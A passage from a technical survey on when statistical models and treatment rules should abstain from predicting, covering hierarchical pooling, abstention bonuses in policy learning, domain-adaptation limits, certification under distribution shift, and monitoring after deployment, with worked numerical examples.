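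When effects among the 4% varied little, the method did about as well as its competitors, which included random forests and two simple forms of Bayesian pooling. When the effects varied more, its error was up to 50% lower than the best competitor's and up to 80% lower than that of the same tree without a basin.

The reason is the same as in the four contexts. If 96% of people have an effect of 0.30 and 4% have an effect of 10, the average is 0.69, more than twice the effect for the 96%. A Cauchy distribution is a severe test because its extreme values are so large that the sample average does not converge as the sample grows. The simulation therefore shows how much a small group can distort an estimate, but real groups may distort it much less.

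### The case for pooling

Most meta-analyses pool evidence with a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats the true effects in different contexts as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and moves each estimate towards the centre of that distribution. If the centre is m, the true effects have variance s² and an estimate has sampling variance v, the adjusted estimate is

m + (s² / (s² + v)) × (estimate − m)

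The adjustment moves noisy estimates much more than precise ones. In the four contexts, the sampling variance of 0.0001 is tiny compared with the spread of the effects, so the adjusted estimates stay very close to 0.28, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.90. This is more useful than the basin because it also gives a good estimate for the fourth context. Using the pooled prediction of 0.45 is much cruder than the method most meta-analysts use.

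The two approaches differ more when the estimates are noisier. Suppose the sampling variance is 0.03, and an analyst estimates s² by subtracting it from the observed variance of 0.09. The hierarchical model then moves the average estimate for the first three contexts from 0.30 to 0.35, and the estimate for the fourth from 0.90 to 0.75. With σ² still at 0.05, the basin method predicts 0.30 for the first three and abstains on the fourth.

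If the programme works differently in the fourth context, the hierarchical model has made three good predictions worse, but if 0.90 was partly luck, moving it towards the others is the right correction. Four estimates are too few to tell which is true. An analyst can also choose a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, which moves outliers less and reduces their effect on the other contexts.

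Breza and colleagues object that a hierarchical model produces a prediction for every context, with no option to recommend a new study instead. But some planners have to act now, and an uncertain estimate is more useful to them than none. The model can also provide the uncertainty of each estimate, so an analyst could recommend more research wherever it is too large.

Breza and colleagues show that the basin method corresponds to a Bayesian prior in which effects outside the basin follow the simple model exactly, and effects inside it can be any distance from the model's predictions. People with this prior would ignore the old prediction once they had new evidence from a context in the basin. With a less extreme prior, they would still give the old prediction some weight, about 12% if effects in the basin typically differ from it by 0.6 and the new evidence has a variance of 0.05.

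### Grouping by the size of the effect

A tree forms groups by dividing people according to their characteristics. Montiel Olea, Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Theory for the Archetype Discovery Problem*, asked whether this is the best way to summarise many effects in a fixed number of groups. They first considered a researcher who knows every effect and cannot abstain. They proved that this researcher minimises squared error by sorting the effects by size and cutting the sorted list into sections, without using the characteristics. A standard algorithm finds the best cuts exactly.

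In one test, effects were largest at the centre of a square and declined in rings towards the edges. With ten groups, the average squared error was 0.0006 for the sorted list and 0.0094 for a tree, about 16 times as large. This test favoured the sorted list because the effects were known exactly and a tree can only divide the square into rectangles.

Groups of this kind can be hard to describe to a policymaker. "Households with low consumption in India" is a clear description, but a policymaker can't tell who belongs to "types with an effect between 0.2 and 0.3" until someone has estimated the effect for each type. If a tree represents the effects, each group is a combination of the tree's leaves, so it is as easy to describe as the leaves are.

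When the effects are uncertain, the best procedure depends on what the researcher wants to minimise. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that, to minimise average loss under a given prior, the researcher should calculate each type's expected effect given the data, sort these expected effects, and cut the sorted list into groups. Hierarchical models produce this kind of estimate, so the result supports grouping types by their pooled estimates.

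They show that, in the worst case, sorting the unpooled estimates is close to the best possible approach once the estimates are precise enough. Their limit on regret is proportional to √(log(2N) / I), where N is again the number of types and I measures the precision of each type's estimate, much like a sample size. This limit grows slowly as types are added and shrinks only when each estimate improves. In the theorem of Breza and colleagues, having more types helps instead, because the theorem covers only simple groupings that combine many types.

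Montiel Olea and colleagues also studied a version with the same loss for abstaining, σ², in which the researcher must either predict for a whole group or abstain on all of it. In this version, choosing the groups before deciding where to abstain can lead to a higher loss than making both choices together. Suppose four equally common types have effects of 0, 2, 3 and 5, the researcher must form two groups, and σ² = 1. Ordinary clustering gives {0, 2} and {3, 5}. Each group has a variance of 1, so predicting and abstaining are equally good and the total loss is 1. If the groups are instead {2, 3} and {0, 5}, predicting 2.5 for the first and abstaining on the second gives a total loss of 0.625.

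The abstention group in this example combines the two most different types. Finding such groups is harder than ordinary clustering, and the researchers know of no fast algorithm that always finds them. They do have one for the case where each group must be an unbroken section of the sorted list. In the example, this restriction raises the lowest possible loss to 0.75. The rule that achieves this loss predicts one extreme type by itself and abstains on the other three. Breza and colleagues' minimum group size would prevent this.

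They applied the restricted version to estimated effects from a trial of incentives for childhood vaccination in villages in Haryana, India. As they lowered the penalty for abstaining, the method first stopped giving predictions for the groups with the smallest and largest estimated effects. The villages where incentives work best, which a policymaker may be looking for, may therefore be among the first for which a cautious researcher declines to give a figure.

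### Types with no data

Breza and colleagues' theorem requires a finite sampling variance for every type, which, as they note, rules out types with no observations. They ask whether evidence carries over between the six countries where trials took place. Finding out whether households in a seventh country belong in one of the groups or in the basin would require data from that country, just as placing hospital C's patients would require outcomes from that hospital.

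An analyst could overlook that a household lies outside the evidence, because a tree returns an answer for any household whose record has the right fields. If the tree divides households only by consumption and assets, it will give a household in a seventh country the same prediction as a household with similar wealth in Ghana. The tree does not abstain, and the regret bound does not cover the result. The analyst could put every unseen country in the basin, but this would be a precaution chosen in advance, not a finding of the method.

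A hierarchical model can predict the effect in an unseen context. In the noisier version of the four contexts, it predicts an effect of 0.45 for a fifth, with a 95% range at least as wide as −0.03 to 0.93. That range reflects how much the four contexts differ, but it depends on the fifth coming from the same distribution, which data from the first four cannot confirm.

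## Learning a treatment rule that may decline to recommend

After estimating a treatment's effect, a planner must still decide whom to treat. Policy learning searches directly for a rule to make that decision, among simple candidates such as "treat everyone over 50". A rule that is allowed to abstain can leave some people without a recommendation.

Learning a treatment rule is harder than learning to classify, because a patient's record shows the outcome with a drug or without it, never both. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, point out that the correct label for each patient would be the best treatment, which nobody can know. An analyst can therefore only estimate the average outcome a rule would produce.

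The usual estimate, like the method of Breza and colleagues, gives more weight to the outcomes of people whose treatment was rare. Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, and a quarter of similar patients received a drug at random. Each treated patient's outcome then counts four times towards the average outcome with the drug, so 0.6 becomes 2.4. The estimate therefore gets noisier as the drug gets rarer.

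### A bonus for abstaining

Sawarni and colleagues value an abstention at the average of the person's outcomes with and without treatment, plus a fixed bonus p. Choosing between the two options by coin flip would give the same average without the bonus.

Let m be the average of the two expected outcomes and τ the treatment effect. The better option is worth m + |τ|/2 and abstaining is worth m + p, so abstaining is better when |τ| is below 2p. With p = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.04. If the expected outcome is 0.53 with treatment and 0.50 without, abstaining is better because it is worth 0.535. If the expected outcome with treatment is 0.56 instead, treating is better because abstaining is worth 0.55.

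The bonus for abstaining comes from work on classification. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) uses Chow's rule with a penalty of 1/2 − p for abstaining, slightly below the expected loss from guessing between two answers. With p = 0.01 the penalty is 0.49, so the system should answer whenever it is at least 51% likely to be right.

An analyst who knew every person's treatment effect could apply the cut-off directly. Otherwise, one option is to estimate each person's effect and abstain if the estimate is too uncertain. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) does this by setting a threshold on the uncertainty due to limited data. Sawarni and colleagues compare whole rules instead of estimating individual effects, which may follow a complicated pattern.

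### Abstaining where good rules disagree

Their algorithm takes a class of permitted rules, such as small decision trees, and works as follows:

1. Split the data in half at random.
2. On the first half, find the rule with the highest estimated average outcome. Call it the leader.
3. Collect the near-best rules, whose estimates are too close to the leader's for the data to separate them. The permitted gap is wider for rules that disagree with the leader about more people, because those comparisons are noisier.
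4. Turn each near-best rule into an abstaining one, which follows the leader where the two agree and abstains where they disagree.
5. On the second half, choose the abstaining rule with the highest estimated value, counting the bonus.

Suppose the permitted rules treat everyone over some age. The leader's cut-off is 50, and a rule with a cut-off of 60 is near-best. The abstaining version treats people over 60, leaves those under 50 untreated, and makes no recommendation for the 20% of patients in between. If the treatment's average effect on that group is 0.01, treating them, as the leader does, yields 0.005 above m, while abstaining yields 0.02. Abstaining adds 0.015 per person in the group, or 0.003 per person across the population. If the average effect is 0.10, treating them yields 0.05, which is better than abstaining. The leader is itself one of the near-best rules, so the algorithm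 can also choose never to abstain.

This comparison depends on the average effect in the band. If treatment adds 0.30 for half of these patients and subtracts 0.30 for the rest, the average is zero and the algorithm abstains, even though every individual effect is far above the cut-off in size. The algorithm can therefore abstain either because of near ties or because the permitted rules fit badly, and its output does not indicate the reason.

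The algorithm does not reward abstaining on patients who are missing from the data, because step 5 adds up estimated values over sampled patients only. This is true even when near-best rules recommend different treatments for the missing patients. The theory also assumes that the system will serve the population from which the sample came.

### Why the bonus speeds up learning

Regret here is the value of the best permitted rule that never abstains, minus the value of the learned rule with its bonuses included. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

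regret ≤ C × (d × log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p × n × κ²)

where n is the sample size, C is an unspecified constant, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the permitted rules are. A single age cut-off has d = 1. Everyone must have had at least a chance κ of receiving each option. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(pn). If abstentions earn no bonus, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

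The slower rate arises when near-best rules disagree. Suppose two rules make different recommendations for a share D of people. Leaving out constants, an analyst with n observations can estimate the difference between the rules' values to within about √(D/n), so picking the wrong rule can lose about that much. Abstaining wherever the rules disagree gives the average of their values plus pD. The possible loss is then roughly √(D/n) − pD.

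With 10,000 people and p = 0.02, this expression is largest at D = 0.0625, where it equals 0.00125. Without the bonus, the loss can reach 0.01. Quadrupling the sample to 40,000 people cuts the maximum loss with the bonus to a quarter, about 0.0003, but only halves the maximum loss without it, to 0.005.

Analysts already knew that regret can shrink this quickly when every effect is at least some size h, called the margin, and the best possible rule is among the permitted ones. Sawarni and colleagues describe the bonus as a "synthetic" margin. Some effects may still be close to zero, but the system no longer has to determine which option is better in those cases, because abstaining earns more than either. The best possible rule also doesn't need to be among the permitted ones.

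Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy had proved a similar bound for classification and noted that p need only be slightly above zero to give the faster rate. A smaller p still makes the bound larger. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the factor of 1/p is unnecessary in classification when the labels contain no noise and one of the permitted rules is always right. Treatment outcomes are noisy, so that result does not apply to them.

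The faster rate may also matter only with a lot of data. One example is a single age cut-off, with a trial that treats half its participants and δ = 0.05. If the unspecified constants in both bounds are 1, the bound with the bonus becomes the smaller one only above about 150,000 people when p = 0.02, and above about 4,600 when p = 0.10. The true constants could make these figures much larger or smaller.

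In hospital records, each patient's chance of receiving the treatment is unknown, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate it. They also predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For a treated patient with an outcome of 0.6, a predicted outcome of 0.5 and a 25% chance of treatment, the corrected value with treatment is 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0.9. For an untreated patient, the value with treatment is the predicted outcome with treatment.

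This correction depends on the product of the two estimation errors. With 10,000 patients, two errors of about 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which is small enough to keep the faster rate. The correction works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

### Falling back on the existing policy

Sawarni and colleagues also use the algorithm to improve an existing policy safely, changing it only after a statistical test shows a benefit. On one part of the data, they learn an abstaining rule for each of five bonuses (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20). They combine each rule with the existing policy, which decides wherever the rule abstains. They then test the combined policies on the rest of the data, starting with the smallest bonus, and adopt the first whose improvement has a lower confidence bound above zero. Each test is allowed a 1% chance of a mistake,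 to keep the overall chance at 5%.

Abstaining can help a policy pass because it leaves more people's treatment unchanged, which makes the estimated improvement less noisy. Suppose one policy changes treatment for half the population and another changes it for 10%, and both improve the average outcome by 0.03. With 2,500 test cases and a variance of 1 for each changed person, the standard errors are about 0.014 and 0.006. The lower bounds are then about −0.003 and 0.015, so only the narrower policy passes.

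Here p is only a tuning parameter. Nobody has to receive the bonus, because the test measures outcomes when the existing policy decides the cases where the rule declines to recommend.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people with five characteristics, each between 0 and 1. The treatment effect was 2 × (X₁ + X₂ − 1), so treatment helped when the first two characteristics added up to more than 1. They varied the sample size from 200 to 5,000, as well as the noise and the gap between the existing policy and the best one. They ran each setting 100 times according to the main text, but 500 times according to the appendix. They compared their method with two versions of an older one and with simple welfare maximisation, which picks the rule with the highest estimated value and tests it once against the existing policy.

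The new method adopted a worse policy in at most 5% of runs, as intended. With 500 cases or fewer, simple welfare maximisation did better. With 1,000 cases or more, the new method improved on the existing policy most often and had the largest average gain among the policies it adopted. Its extra data split and stricter tests may explain why it did worse in small samples.

These simulated effects were large, with an average size of about 0.67, so the sample could need to be much larger in practice. The test also checks only the average. A policy that adds 0.05 for the 80% of patients in hospital A and subtracts 0.10 for the 20% in hospital B improves the average by 0.02, and could pass with enough data.

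*SNPL* (2025) describes a related method that requires lower bounds above zero for several goals at once and returns the existing policy if no candidate meets this requirement. An analyst could use it to protect more than one outcome.

### The bonus as protection against a shift

The bonus has another interpretation, in which the fallback really is a coin flip. Suppose the outcomes may have changed since the data were collected, for example because a new version of a vaccine has replaced the one studied. For each type of person, the expected outcomes with and without treatment may have moved by a total of α. A planner wants the rule with the highest worst-case average outcome.

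If the planner commits to one option, the whole shift can fall on that option and lower the value by α. Flipping a coin gives each option only half the weight, so the shift can lower the value by at most α/2. This worst-case advantage of α/2 has the same effect as a bonus of p = α/2 for flipping the coin. Sawarni and colleagues proved that a rule's worst-case value equals its value with this bonus, minus α.

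With α = 0.04, the bonus is 0.02 and the cut-off is again 0.04. If the expected outcomes are 0.52 with treatment and 0.50 without, the worst cases are 0.48 for treating, 0.46 for not treating and 0.49 for a coin flip, so the coin flip has the best worst case. The planner should commit to one option only if the estimated effect is larger than the possible shift. Flipping a coin resembles Manski's proposal to split a population between two treatments.

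The proof holds the mix of people fixed, so it covers a bounded concept shift but not covariate shift. It also depends on the two options sharing one limit on the shift. If a new strain of a disease could lower both outcomes by α at once, the coin flip would also lose α and have no advantage.

Someone also has to choose α, and how far outcomes will move elsewhere can't be determined from the original data. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (2024) also keeps the mix of people fixed and requires a limit on the shift in advance, although it measures the shift differently.

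### Can the fallback earn the bonus?

The 1/(pn) bound applies to a score that includes a bonus of p for every abstention, whatever happens to the person afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues scored another set of simulations in the same way, adding 0.05 for each abstention. The abstaining rule usually scored higher than simple welfare maximisation, but because the score included this bonus, the comparison does not show that people were better off.

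If the actual fallback after an abstention is a coin flip, regret still shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate. But an existing policy can do worse than a coin flip. For example, if the treatment effect is 0.10 and the current policy treats nobody, an abstention is worth 0.05 less than the average of the two outcomes, whereas the theory assumes it is worth p more than that average.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy suggest thinking of the fallback as an expert who does only slightly better than guessing. This is a modest requirement in classification, where being right 52% of the time gives p = 0.02. It is much more demanding for treatments, because the gain from a right choice depends on the size of the effect. Someone who picks the better option with probability q gains (2q − 1) × |τ|/2 above the average of the two options. If |τ| is below 2p, even perfect choices gain less than p. So if everyone with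 the same record has the same effect, nobody can achieve the bonus by choosing treatments for people below the cut-off.

A doctor could improve outcomes by knowing something that the record leaves out. Suppose that among patients with identical records, a drug raises the outcome by 0.10 for half and lowers it by 0.10 for the rest. The drug's average effect is zero, but a doctor who identifies the better option 70% of the time raises the average outcome by (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.02.

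If doctors used such knowledge in the past, however, their treated and untreated patients differed in ways that the record does not show. The theorem for hospital records assumes there are no such differences. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns treatment at random, but for the same reason it contains no evidence on how well doctors choose. An analyst would need separate data to justify the bonus.

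Other researchers replace the assumed bonus with observed outcomes. Ghoummaid and Shalit score a deferral by the outcome that followed the expert's own choice, and allow for a limited influence from information missing from the record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that individual outcomes are noisy, which can make the learned rule unreliable. They instead base deferral on how much the ranges of possible outcomes under the two treatments overlap. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) also uses observed outcomes to value deferrals, and advises checking which patients the system defers most often. All three approaches assume that clinicians will choose treatments for deferred patients as they did before, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

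If the system abstained because its permitted rules were too simple, further analysis can also obtain the bonus. Sawarni and colleagues consider the case where every effect is at least h in size and set p = h/2, so the better option is always worth at least p more than the average. They use a third portion of the data to learn a more flexible rule for the people on whom the system abstained. The final rule never abstains, and its regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n if the permitted rules can disagree about only a limited number of types of people, such as those defined by age in whole years. Without that limit, the rate depends on how accurately the analyst can estimate the effects.

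In the example with patients aged 50 to 60, this extra step could help if the effects were 0.30 and −0.30 and the record showed which patients had which effect. If all the effects were close to zero, a more flexible rule would bring almost no benefit.

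## Using a model in a setting with no labelled cases

All the checks described so far need labelled cases from the group or place in question, and hospital C has none.

### Two worlds with the same records

The model gives every record from C a confidence of 0.90. In a good world its accuracy there is 0.95, as at A, and in a bad world it is 0.70, as at B. In both worlds the errors fall evenly across the records, and the records from C and the labelled cases from A and B look the same. No abstention rule can suit both worlds:

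1. The rule can use the labelled cases from A and B, the unlabelled records from C, and perhaps a random number.
2. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds.
3. The rule therefore answers any given record from C with the same probability in both worlds.
4. With an abstention price of 0.20, the system should answer in the good world and abstain in the bad one, just as it should answer at A and abstain at B. No rule does both, so every rule has some regret in at least one of them.

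The same problem limits guarantees. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that the error rate on answered cases is at most 10%, whichever world is real. In the bad world that rate is 30% no matter which records the system answers, so the system must have at least a 95% chance of abstaining on all records. By step 3, it has the same chance of abstaining on all of them in the good world, where it could safely answer every one, and more unlabelled records from C would not change this.

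The bad world can fit the evidence from A and B in two ways. Patients with identical records may have different outcomes at C than at A or B, which is concept shift. Or C's patients may be unlike any at A or B, so the labelled cases contain no information about them. Deciding between the worlds requires assuming that one of them is impossible or unlikely.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three such assumptions: that the inputs in the two settings are similar, that some rule in the permitted class does well in both, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same (covariate shift). They proved that covariate shift is not enough for successful learning, even when combined with either of the other two. Covariate shift is weak by itself because the two settings may share no inputs. If hospital A's blood pressure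 monitor rounds to even numbers and hospital C's to odd ones, no reading occurs at both, so any outcomes at C are consistent with covariate shift.

Much stronger assumptions can still leave an enormous need for data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a case where a single labelled example from the new setting would identify a perfect rule. Without that example, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), no method can succeed if the total number of labelled and unlabelled cases is below

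√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|)

where ε is the permitted error rate, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and |X| is the number of possible records. A record with 40 yes-or-no entries has about 1.1 trillion possible forms. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the minimum is about 940,000 cases. Roughly speaking, the method can link the two settings only through records that turn up in both samples, and such matches are rare in smaller samples. Most of the cases can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are often cheap.

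### Reweighting the calibration cases

If covariate shift holds and the two settings overlap, an engineer can reweight the labelled cases to resemble the new setting. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration cases are patients under 70 and the other 200 are older. The model's error rate is 5% for the younger group and 20% for the older group, or 8% overall. At hospital C, half of the patients are in the older group. The engineer gives each younger case a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the estimated error rate to 12.5%. This estimate is correct if each age group has the same error rate at C as in the calibration data.

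The weight, called the density ratio, is how common an input is in the new setting divided by how common it is in the old one. When records are detailed, engineers often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two settings' inputs apart, which requires no outcomes. The ratio is bounded if no kind of input is more than B times as common in the new setting as in the old one, for some fixed number B.

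Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few cases can have most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). It is 640 in the example and would be 246 if 90% of C's patients were older.

### Certify or refuse

A system can meet a limit on its error rate by answering almost nobody. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore add a coverage floor. An operator promises to answer at least a share β of cases in the new setting, with at most a share α of the answers wrong. The method either certifies a threshold that keeps both promises or refuses:

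1. Before looking at the data, list the candidate thresholds and divide the inputs into K groups, within which the density ratio is assumed constant.
2. Estimate each group's weight from how common it is in each setting.
3. For each threshold, score a labelled case 1 − α if the system answers it wrongly, −α if it answers correctly, and 0 if it abstains. With α = 0.10, these scores are 0.9, −0.1 and 0. A weighted average below zero means that fewer than 10% of the answers would be wrong in the new setting. The threshold passes if an upper confidence bound on this average is below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
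4. Check what share of unlabelled cases from the new setting the threshold would answer. It passes if a lower confidence bound on this share is at least β.
5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, use the one with the highest bound on coverage. If there are none, refuse and report which test failed.

If the assumption about the groups holds, the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most δ, which Liu and colleagues set at 5%.

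More data is needed as the floor gets closer to the highest share of cases the system can answer within the error limit. Suppose the system could answer at most 70% of cases while keeping errors to 10%. A floor of 60% then leaves a slack s of 0.10. The number of labelled cases needed is proportional to β/(κs)², where κ measures how far the error rate near the 70% mark exceeds the limit. The number of unlabelled cases needed is proportional to β/s², so halving the slack quadruples both numbers.

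The groups in step 1 are essential. Liu and colleagues prove that if an engineer knows only that the density ratio is at most B, no valid method can reliably certify every feasible case, even with a fixed amount of slack and no matter how much data it has. The ratio could vary in a pattern too irregular for any finite sample to reveal.

A simulation then covered 1,024 settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. A version of the method given the exact weights issued certificates in 583 settings. The version usable in practice, which estimates the weights, issued them in only 8. Neither issued a false certificate. A simpler rule that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, but a guarantee failed in about 18% of its runs.

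In one simulated setting, the version with exact weights needed 16,384 cases to certify in every run. The usable version, which estimates the weights, needed 1,048,576, 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may not explain the whole increase. Finer groups also require more cases. With about a million cases, the usable version certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16 or more.

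To test the method on real data, the researchers calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used NewsQA, a set about news stories, as the new setting. The operator promised to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% wrong. The method refused to certify two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in all 1,000 runs for each. Using labelled news questions, the researchers then estimated that Llama could have answered about 5% of questions within the error limit and DeepSeek about 21%, so refusing was probably right. The simpler rule certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 28% of Llama's answers were wrong.

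But the method never issued a certificate in 99% of the simulated settings, so it might well have refused here even if the target had been achievable. The paper has no example of a certificate on real data. In one simulation, the weights varied within a group in a way related to the errors, and the method issued false certificates without any warning sign. This could happen at hospital C if one group were "over 70" and C's patients in that group were mostly in their nineties.

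### When the inputs can change in any way

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the limit on the density ratio, so the new inputs can be anything, including examples chosen by an adversary. They assumed instead that a single rule from a known class gives the right answer to every case in both settings. Their algorithm fits a rule to the labelled cases, then looks for other rules in the class that agree with it on those cases but disagree on many new ones. It abstains where they disagree. Sawarni and colleagues' method for treatment rules uses disagreement in a similar way.

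Suppose a complication affects exactly the patients within some unbroken range of ages. The labelled patients are aged 40 to 60, and those over 50 had it and the rest did not. Any range that fits these cases excludes a 20-year-old, since a range containing both 20 and 55 would also contain 45. The system can therefore answer for a 20-year-old despite having no labelled patients of that age. It should abstain for an 80-year-old, because the ranges 50–60 and 50–90 both fit.

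With high probability, wrong answers make up at most a share ε of all the new cases, and the system would abstain on at most a share ε of cases like the labelled ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of cases from each setting and d is the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility used for treatment rules. But the guarantee sets no minimum on the share of new cases the system answers, so if everyone at hospital C were over 80, it could abstain on all of them. The guarantee is also weaker when no rule is always right, as with most medical outcomes.

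Finding the disagreements can take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Kalai and Kanade that makes this kind of learning efficient, given a subroutine for "reliable" learning, which finds rules that almost never make one type of error.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead make a single decision for the whole setting, either to answer every case or to answer none. Their algorithm compares the inputs from the two settings. If the inputs pass its test, it returns a rule with a low error rate in the new setting, and otherwise it returns nothing. The test must usually pass when the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, which rules out an algorithm that always refuses. There is no such guarantee when the distributions differ.

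The efficient algorithms cover decision trees and rules that divide cases with one or more flat boundaries. They require the training inputs to follow a multidimensional bell curve or to behave like independent coin flips. Hospital records do neither, so this result is further from practical use than reweighting.

### Scores and intervals under measured shift

Most deployed systems have none of these guarantees, so their behaviour under shift has to be tested. Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence scores on increasingly corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images came from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, accuracy on the answered cases fell further below what an ideal selector could achieve with the same model. The model made more errors, and the scores became less useful for identifying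 them.

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of producing prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. The intervals were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. On test data like the training data, the methods' average success rates ranged from 81% to 96%. Under the most severe shifts, the rates for the 11 methods that always answer fell to between 40% and 75%.

Tree-based models and a Gaussian process failed in different ways. Tree-based models give the same prediction for everything beyond their training range. Two of them, trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing, predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, but the actual average was 25.4. The Gaussian process, a model whose prediction intervals widen away from its training data, included every true value on a ship-engine dataset, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole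 range of values.

The twelfth method can abstain. It reweights the calibration cases by an estimated density ratio and adds the new case's own weight to the total. If the new case's weight is more than 5% of the total, no finite interval can be justified, so the method abstains.

| Dataset | Shift | Abstained | Success rate when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Older than any training sample | 97% | 67% |
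| Power plant output | Hotter weather | 95% | 93% |
| Building heating | More glazing | 100% | None answered |
| Yacht resistance | Higher speed | 100% | None answered |
| Ship engine decay | Higher speed | 100% | None answered |
| Jet engine life | New type of fault | 37% | 97% |
| Air sensor readings | Autumn to winter | 68% | 95% |

In the first five rows, the new inputs lay outside the training range, and the method was right to abstain on nearly all of them, but about a third of its few answers on concrete were wrong. The last two rows are concept shifts, where the new inputs overlap with the training inputs and the method answers more often. Its success rate on these was good, but the method doesn't guarantee this, because reweighting can't correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

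Under a milder shift, where the new inputs overlapped with the training data, abstention depended on the effective sample size. The method abstained on 76% of cases in the yacht dataset, where the effective sample size was 7, and on at most 1% in the four datasets where it was above 120. In the six datasets where the exact weights were known, using them did not reduce abstention, which was 28%, compared with 26% for estimated weights. Estimated weights increased abstention much more in *Certify or Refuse*, probably because that method adds a margin for errors in the weights, while this method treats the estimates as exact.

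The air sensors also show that tests on earlier data can give little warning of a later drop in performance. Four methods had success rates of 93% to 97% on held-out readings from before December. From December to March, the Gaussian process had a success rate of only 69% to 74%.

### Labels that arrive after deployment

A system that gets some labels while it operates can correct its threshold later. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for language models that choose among fixed options, such as where to send a support ticket. The system sets a threshold for each known type of data and uses a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs or after an alarm. When a batch of labelled cases arrives from a new setting, it uses them to certify a separate threshold for that setting. It also retrains the model, but keeps the update only if accuracy improves on held-out cases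 without falling much on older ones.

Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen, so they counted failures instead. They set a target error rate of 10%. With their learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With the highest class probability, using a threshold certified in the same way, it exceeded the target in 5 to 15. Choosing thresholds by distance from known data made little difference. They left distance out of the score itself because, in an earlier design, the system learned to treat unfamiliar inputs as likely errors, which was true for only some shifts.

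*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continuously checks a model's error rate. The system requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper confidence bound on the recent error rate. If the bound is above a limit, the system abstains and schedules retraining or a return to an older model. Otherwise it keeps answering and makes only adjustments that need few resources.

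Suppose the limit on the error rate is 20% and 10% of the sampled answers are wrong. With 100 labels, a standard 95% upper bound on the error rate (Hoeffding's inequality) is about 22%, so the system abstains, but with 400 labels the bound falls to about 16% and the system answers. The paper uses a wider bound that remains valid however often the system checks it.

The test used a stream of Camelyon17 images whose source changed from one hospital to another, with labels arriving 50 steps late. Costs combine labelling, retraining and other actions, in arbitrary units.

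| Method | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain on uncertain cases | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Full system without the error bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Adapt the model constantly | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Full system | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Abstaining on uncertain cases required little but left many violations, which fits the evidence that confidence scores become less reliable under shift. The error bound also works under concept shift because it uses outcomes from the current setting. But it describes recent cases, so a change that doesn't show in the inputs can go unnoticed until labels from after the change arrive. At hospital C, the system would therefore have to abstain at first, while staff compared its withheld answers with patient outcomes.

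### Treating settings as random draws

If nobody can wait for labels, an analyst can ask how well the model has moved between other settings. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, treat each setting as a random draw from a larger population of settings. The transfer error is the error of a model that a researcher fits in some settings and uses in another. With data from n settings, the analyst fits the model on every possible choice of r settings and tests it on each of the others. If e is the value that a share τ of these errors do not exceed, then

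P(error in a new setting ≤ e) ≥ τ × (n − r)/(n + 1)

The factor (n − r)/(n + 1) accounts for the missing setting. The settings must be exchangeable, but the result requires no assumption about how inputs or outcomes differ between them, so it covers both covariate shift and concept shift.

Andrews and colleagues applied this to 44 groups of people who had stated how much money they considered equivalent to a lottery. They compared economic models of risk attitudes with two "black box" methods, random forests and kernel regression. When they trained and tested on the same group, the black boxes were slightly better. The best economic model's error averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest.

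They then trained the models on one group and tested their predictions on another, with τ = 0.95. This gave forecast intervals for the transfer error, each with at least an 86% chance of containing the error in a new group. The intervals for the black boxes and the economic models overlapped, but the upper ends were about twice as high for the black boxes.

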